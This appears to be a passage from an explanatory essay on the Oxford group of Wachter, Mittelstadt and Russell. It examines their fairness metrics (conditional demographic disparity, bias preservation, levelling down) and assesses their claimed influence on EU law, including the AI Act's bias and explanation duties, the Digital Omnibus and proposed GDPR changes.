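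The paper presents CDD as an early warning and as a common set of figures for both sides in court. CDD does not give a pass or fail result. The paper also recommends measuring the size of a disparity rather than testing its statistical significance, because in a system that makes millions of decisions even a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

### Objections to CDD

Whether CDD gives a misleading result depends on the condition chosen. If the two streams in the example need different skills and applicants choose freely between them, a court might accept stream as a legitimate factor. If the employer steers women towards stream B, the stream is part of the discrimination and CDD conceals it. The calculation is the same in both cases, so whether the condition is legitimate remains a legal question. The group acknowledges that developers may choose conditions that make their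 systems look fair, and says they should publish their choices so that others can challenge them. Publication helps, but a company could still try twenty conditions and publish only the most favourable one.

If a court treated CDD as the test for a prima facie case, the employer in the example would show a disparity of zero and might never have to defend its use of streams. In *Seymour-Smith* the Court described a comparison of men and women in the workforce, with no further conditions. Reasons for a gap normally come up later, when the defendant has to justify it. It is therefore safer to give the court both the raw and the conditional disparity, and to treat the condition as part of the employer's defence. This is consistent with the paper's treatment of Berkeley, where the raw gap is evidence of disparity and the choice of department is a possible justification.

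CDD also matches the gold standard less closely than the paper suggests. The Court compared the proportion of each sex that could meet the rule, whereas CDD compares each group's share of the accepted and the rejected. An appendix proves that when one kind of gap is zero the other is too, but the two can differ greatly in size. In one of the paper's examples, an employer refuses to hire men with beards. About 37% of British men have facial hair and, on the paper's assumptions, 0.8% are Sikhs, all of them bearded. Sikhs would then be about 2% of the rejected and none of the accepted, a disparity of 2 points. That is no larger than the gap that remains at Berkeley, yet the employer has excluded every Sikh man while accepting more than 60% of other men. A court would need to see acceptance rates alongside CDD to notice this difference in treatment.

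Averaging can also hide disparities. A disparity of 20 points against women in one department and 20 points in their favour in another of equal size gives a CDD of zero. The paper advises analysts to test a subgroup separately when they already have reason to suspect bias there, but not to search through every subgroup, because some will look biased by chance.

An organisation can calculate CDD only if it knows or infers people's ethnicity, sex or other protected characteristics. European data protection law discourages collecting such data, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell acknowledge that asking for it is "not a neutral request". Most fairness metrics have the same problem, and the AI Act's rules on bias also touch on it. Companies such as Amazon have used CDD despite this problem.

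### Metrics that preserve past bias

CDD does not specify what a developer should aim for when building a model. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that most fairness metrics set the wrong goal because they treat past decisions as a neutral standard.

Their main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 after the pandemic stopped A-level exams. It adjusted pupils' grades to match their school's earlier results, so a strong pupil at a weak school could not do much better than previous pupils had. After protests, the authorities raised grades in line with teachers' predictions. This corrected what the paper calls technical bias, an error the system had added, but not social bias, the unequal schooling that had shaped the earlier results.

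"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" calls a fairness metric bias-preserving if a model that reproduces every past decision in its data would always satisfy it, and bias-transforming if such a model could fail it. Most bias-preserving metrics compare error rates between groups, while most bias-transforming metrics compare how often each group gets a favourable decision.

In another invented example, an employer's past managers accepted 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and a model copies those decisions exactly. Measured against the old decisions, the model makes no errors for either sex, so it satisfies "equalised odds", a popular metric that requires equal error rates. But it keeps the 30-point gap in acceptance rates, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates.

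Real models make mistakes, which changes the result somewhat. Suppose the model accepts 80% of the people whom managers accepted and 10% of those whom they rejected, for both sexes. It still satisfies equalised odds, but it accepts 52 men and 31 women, a gap of 21 points. In general, the new gap is the old one multiplied by the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 80% and 10%. Equalised odds can shrink an inherited gap this way, but only because the model is less accurate, and the gap disappears only when the model's decisions are unrelated to the past ones.

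Wachter and colleagues applied their test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review and counted 13 as bias-preserving. Eleven qualify outright, and the other two only if a model can make perfect predictions without using the protected characteristic. The remaining seven are bias-transforming and include demographic parity and its conditional version.

### The argument from substantive equality

The legal argument depends on a distinction between formal equality, which means treating like cases alike, and substantive equality, which also takes account of the disadvantages that groups start with. Drawing on legal scholarship and the Court's case law, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, while bias-preserving metrics serve only formal equality.

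The paper then describes how a discrimination claim might proceed. If a field such as recruitment has a history of unequal treatment and an employer uses a model designed to reproduce past decisions, a claimant could cite the known inequality to establish a prima facie case. The employer would then have to show that its approach was necessary, which would be difficult because the claimant could argue that a bias-transforming metric was a less harmful alternative.

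Wachter and colleagues consider bias-preserving metrics suitable for diagnosing problems, and for decisions where the correct answer is known, for example from a biopsy, or where a court has already accepted the disparity. They do not claim that these metrics are illegal, but for other decisions in fields with a history of inequality, their checklist recommends a bias-transforming metric wherever the law pursues substantive equality.

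The route to a prima facie case looks too easy, partly because the group had found a year earlier that the Court required a "specific concrete comparison" in some cases and rejected Berlin's figures when the rule applied nationally. Judges this strict may not accept evidence about a whole industry as proof of what one employer's model does. A claimant would probably still need data from the model itself, which the employer holds.

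The claim about less harmful alternatives also depends on the employer's or lender's aim, because an alternative only counts if it serves the same legitimate aim. The paper concedes that a lender that simply enforced demographic parity could give loans to people unable to repay them, which might bankrupt some of them and deepen the inequality. Legal scholars disagree about what substantive equality requires of private companies, and the paper accepts that EU law imposes no clear general duty to dismantle inequality.

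Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics are less distinct mathematically than their names suggest. As the paper notes, equalised odds is conditional parity with the past decision as the condition. A company that conditions CDD on old performance ratings, for example, may therefore preserve nearly as much bias as one that uses equalised odds. The group would reply that a company using a bias-transforming metric has to choose its condition openly. This is an advantage, but it comes more from the disclosure than from the mathematics.

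The strongest practical point in favour of bias-transforming metrics is that they are easier to measure. A bank can always count how many men and women it approves, but it cannot calculate its error rates for the people it refused unless it lends to some of them at random, because otherwise it never learns whether they would have repaid.

### Levelling down

A company can also satisfy a bias-transforming metric in a way that helps nobody. In the example with 60 men and 30 women, the employer could accept 30 men instead of 60. This would reduce demographic disparity to zero, but 30 men would lose their places and no woman would gain one.

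The group's 2023 paper *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* finds that many fairness methods reach equality by levelling down, which means lowering results for the groups that were doing better, or even for everyone. It calls the underlying habit "strict egalitarianism by default". If a metric records only the gap between groups, closing the gap counts as success however it happens. The paper concludes that researchers do not measure and report what is needed to justify levelling down, and it proposes a framework based on harms instead.

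The criticism applies to the group's own recommendations. In the earlier example of the company with 10 Black employees, demographic parity would require the company to harm all 100 white employees too. CDD has the same problem, since it doesn't measure how many people of either group a system accepts. This matters more when a developer uses CDD as a target than when a court uses it as evidence of past treatment. *Bias Preservation* had mentioned the danger in a footnote, citing the legal scholar Sandra Fredman's view that human dignity should rule out treating everyone equally badly.

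### Whether fairness is the right question

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, makes a broader objection in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He argues that the statistical properties of an algorithm have little to do with how people fare in practice. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows they have never allowed independent tests of whether the software can predict who will do the job well. Journalists testing one video-interview tool found that a candidate's score rose when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Software that chose people at random would pass most tests of group fairness, including CDD.

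Narayanan also thinks the fairness movement disguises political choices as technical ones, since nobody can say scientifically how strongly to correct for past inequality. The Oxford group largely agrees. In both of its main papers on discrimination, it says that the choice of conditions and thresholds is political, and it wants courts and legislators to make that choice in public. Narayanan's textbook treats metrics as diagnostic tools, much as the 2020 paper treats CDD, and warns against using them as constraints that a system must satisfy.

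Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell disagree with Narayanan about where reformers should put their effort. Narayanan gives more weight to procedural protections such as explanations and appeals, and points to the Dutch government's resignation in 2021 after an automated system had helped to accuse people of welfare fraud. Better group statistics would not have given those people a way to contest the accusations. But an appeal does little for a woman who never saw the job advert, so the case for routine statistical testing still holds for her.

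## What the group changed in EU AI law

The University of Oxford credits the group with changing regulators' guidance, the AI Act and the products of several large companies. Most of the evidence comes from the university itself. Its fullest account is *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, an impact case study about Wachter's research between March 2017 and December 2020. Oxford wrote it for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, which helps decide how much public research money each British university receives, so the university had a strong incentive to present her influence as favourably as possible. The programme's web page makes further claims in one paragraph and cites no documents.

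If a regulator cites the group, the regulator's staff knew of the work, but they may not have changed anything because of it. A similar idea without a citation is even weaker evidence that the group influenced the regulator.

### The 2018 guidelines

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues warned of a loophole involving nominal reviewers, or "token humans". The main policy claim in the University of Oxford's case study is that the Article 29 Working Party closed this loophole in guidance inspired by Wachter's research.

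The Article 29 Working Party wrote in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Decisions with real human involvement still fall outside Article 22. The guidelines are advisory, and courts can interpret the GDPR differently.

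The evidence that the rule came from Oxford is weaker. An annex lists two of the group's papers, on the right to explanation and on counterfactuals, among about thirty documents that the guidelines "take account of". The list also includes a *New York Times* article and the paper in which Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to explanation was worth pursuing. In the chapter on Article 22, the Working Party credits neither of the group's papers and never mentions counterfactuals, although Oxford claims that the Working Party cited them as good examples of explainable AI.

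The dates don't show whether the papers influenced the guidelines. The regulators first adopted the guidelines on 3 October 2017, three days before the date they give for the counterfactuals paper. They record consulting both papers on 13 December, during the revision. They may have known the earlier paper when they first wrote the rule on token oversight, but the list doesn't show whether they did. The evidence is a citation and a resemblance on the main point.

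Oxford does not mention a closer match between the guidelines and the 2017 paper. The Working Party read Article 15 as covering envisaged consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision", and thought that general information about the factors and their overall weight was enough. This reading is almost identical to the one in the 2017 paper, and the Court of Justice later rejected it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Working Party also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, as the paper had recommended, and the Court later agreed that it is one. If the group did influence the guidelines, it may have helped to narrow the right of access for seven years as well as to rule out sham reviewers.

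### The British amendments

Wachter gave evidence to a House of Commons committee in November 2017, and the committee's 2018 report cites her. Members of the House of Lords tabled four amendments to the Data Protection Bill that Oxford connects with her work. One would have created a right to information about individual decisions that public bodies made based on algorithmic profiling.

The University of Oxford says these amendments came after Wachter's appearance before the Lords committee on AI on 31 October 2017, but the list of amendments it cites is dated 24 October. The sponsors could still have drawn on her paper, which had been online since the start of the year. They later dropped the amendments, so Oxford can claim at most that Parliament discussed the idea.

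### Bias duties in the AI Act

The Oxford Internet Institute claims on the programme's page that conditional demographic disparity (CDD) has influenced the AI Act. The University of Oxford's *Towards better governance of emerging technologies* repeats this and adds that the group's criticism of fairness metrics influenced reforms to EU non-discrimination law. Neither page names a draft, an amendment or an official who used the work. The case study ends in December 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so it cannot confirm the influence on the Act. The group posted its paper on CDD in 2020, early enough to have influenced the proposal.

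The Act's final text gives the claim little support. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them) to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must also take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The article doesn't prescribe a metric or require providers to compare each group's share of the people accepted with its share of the people rejected.

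Article 10 of the AI Act resembles the 2020 paper, but this evidence doesn't show that the paper influenced it. Both link statistical bias to the legal concept of discrimination, a link almost any lawyer drafting an EU rule on bias would have made. Article 10 also leaves the test for bias open, which fits the paper's case against fixed thresholds. But that openness makes the claim of influence nearly impossible to check against the text, since most bias rules would fit the claim equally well. A provider could use conditional demographic disparity (CDD) to comply with Article 10, but it could also use many other metrics.

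The Act does address one practical obstacle to CDD, the lack of sensitive data. Article 10(5) originally let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, to detect and correct bias. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council moved this permission to a new Article 4a through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They also extended it to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and to providers of systems that are not high-risk. Sex and age are not special categories, so ordinary data protection rules govern tests for sex or age discrimination.

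Article 4a sets strict conditions. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. These privacy rules are sensible, but they could work against the group's hope that CDD would give both sides in a lawsuit a common set of figures, because a claimant who sues two years later may find that the company kept the result but deleted the data needed to check it.

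Companies may already use sensitive data to test for bias, but the duty to test has not yet begun. The omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 10, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education and credit scoring. It moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Article 4a does not require deployers to look for bias, or require anyone to look for it in systems outside the high-risk category.

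### The right to explanation in Article 86

Article 86 is much closer to what Wachter and colleagues recommended in 2017. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only when the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

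Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee weighs a credit model's output against other evidence, the decision may fall outside Article 22, but the applicant could still request an explanation under Article 86. This gap in Article 22 was the main concern of the 2017 paper.

The law firm Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* lists several exceptions to Article 86. The right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the water supply, and EU or national law can restrict it further. It also does not apply where EU law already provides the same right. Before the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, AlgoSoc pointed out that Article 86 would add little if the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Now that the Court has found that right in the GDPR,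 Article 86 matters mainly for decisions in which a human plays a real part. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) note in *The Right to Explanation* that the recent Platform Work Directive covers some of these decisions too, by giving people who work through apps a right to human review that includes an explanation.

Article 86 does not require a counterfactual explanation. A deployer could perhaps describe the "main elements" of a decision by listing the factors that influenced it, without telling a rejected applicant what would have changed the result.

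The Commission left the right to explanation out of its 2021 proposal, and the European Parliament added it in its 2023 amendments. Parliament had failed to get such a right into the GDPR, but this time it survived the negotiations. The European consumer organisation BEUC writes in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it "successfully called for" the right. Oxford makes no such claim for Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell on its pages. The right closely resembles their recommendation, but many organisations wanted the same thing by 2023, so similar wording cannot show whose arguments persuaded the negotiators.

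People have formally had this right since 2 August 2026, because the omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III of the Act and the right is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. In practice, hardly anyone seems able to use it yet because of Article 111(2), another amended provision. If a high-risk system is on the market before the Chapter III rules begin, the Act applies to its operators only if they significantly change its design after that date. For Annex III systems the rules begin in December 2027, so every such system now in use was on the market before then. A job applicant rejected today with the help of a recruitment model would do better to rely on the GDPR, if the decision was automated enough to qualify.

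The same provision weakens Article 10. The European Parliament and Council explain in the omnibus's preamble that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it may keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without meeting the bias duties. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

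### Adoption by companies

The group's influence on companies is easier to establish. In December 2020 Amazon released a bias-detection tool in SageMaker, its machine learning service, that calculates CDD on training data. According to the University of Oxford, Amazon's developer guide cites the group's paper and recommends the metric for exploring discrimination under EU and UK law. Amazon did adopt the metric, but Oxford overstates the paper's role by crediting it with coining the concept, since the underlying test dates from 2013. The tool's release also does not show how many customers use it, or whether any of them changed a model as a result.

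Google released its What-If Tool in September 2018 and, according to Oxford, acknowledges the group's 2017 counterfactuals paper as a basis for it. The tool searches a data set for the most similar real example that the model classifies differently, whereas the paper's method generates an altered version of the applicant's own data. Google's list of intended users included developers, product managers, researchers and students, but not the rejected applicants for whom the group had designed its explanations.

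Vodafone South Africa's "Just 4U" payment plans are an example closer to ordinary consumers, and Oxford's case study names a senior Vodafone employee who can corroborate it. The case study also lists IBM, Accenture and the drone insurer Flock. These examples do not justify its description of counterfactual explanations as an industry standard, and it does not say how many people have received one.

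### Wachter's criticism of the Act and the liability rules

In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024), Wachter argues that lobbying by technology companies and member states weakened the AI Act. Her main complaints are that it relies too heavily on companies to regulate and certify themselves, gives authorities weak investigative powers, and contains broad exceptions for business and government.

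Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body. The provider of a hiring or credit model, for example, checks its own compliance. A provider can also conclude that a system within one of the listed uses poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. It must document that conclusion and register the system, but the omnibus reduced the information it must register. On self-certification, the law has moved further from what Wachter wanted since she published her article.

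Wachter also criticised two proposals on compensation. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The other proposal was a revision of the Product Liability Directive, which makes producers pay for damage from defective products. Wachter objected that the liability rules concentrated on material harm and neglected bias, financial loss and harm to society. TechTarget's profile of her lists her as a member of a European Parliament working group on AI liability, so she could take part in this debate directly.

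The EU did not adopt the liability law Wachter wanted. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. The revised Product Liability Directive did pass. It covers software, and member states must apply it to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not trigger liability. A woman who loses a job because of a biased model still has to use non-discrimination law and faces the problems of proof that the group described in 2020.

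### A duty to tell the truth

The group has also proposed a duty that no EU law yet contains. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe a harm they call "careless speech", in which a language model gives a confident, plausible answer that contains a factual error, a misleading reference or a biased account. Each mistake may be too small for anyone to sue over, but the researchers argue that together such answers gradually degrade what a society knows.

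Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell looked for an existing duty of truthfulness in EU human rights law, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the liability directives, and found only limited duties in particular sectors. They therefore proposed a legal duty for providers to reduce careless speech and to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes.

The last part is the hardest to turn into law. A regulator could penalise a company whose model invents court cases, because anyone can check whether a case exists. It is much less clear who should decide the right answer to a disputed historical question, and a company facing fines might settle on one safe official version. That would make knowledge more uniform, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell also fear. They recognise the problem in calling for public participation, but they don't give regulators a test to apply.

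The Act's nearest equivalent requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as artificial, but the mark doesn't indicate whether the content is true. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were on the market before August.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The AI omnibus was half of a larger package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, with advertised savings for business of €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The other half would amend the GDPR, and legislators are still negotiating it. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In November Michael McGrath, the commissioner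 responsible, insisted that simplification did not mean weaker protection (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Article 22 of the GDPR has not yet changed since the group first wrote about it.

The Commission's proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of the conditions under which companies may make them. That would confirm the Court's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition, but it would loosen the exception for contracts. The Article 29 Working Party had held that an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work as well. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the exception even if a human could have made the decision. More lenders and employers could automate their decisions lawfully, although people would keep the right to obtain human intervention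 and contest the result.

A second change could do more damage to the right the Court recognised in 2025. The Commission wants to let controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. The right to explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* depends on the same GDPR article as the right of access, so a company could answer a request like CK's by disputing her motives before explaining anything.
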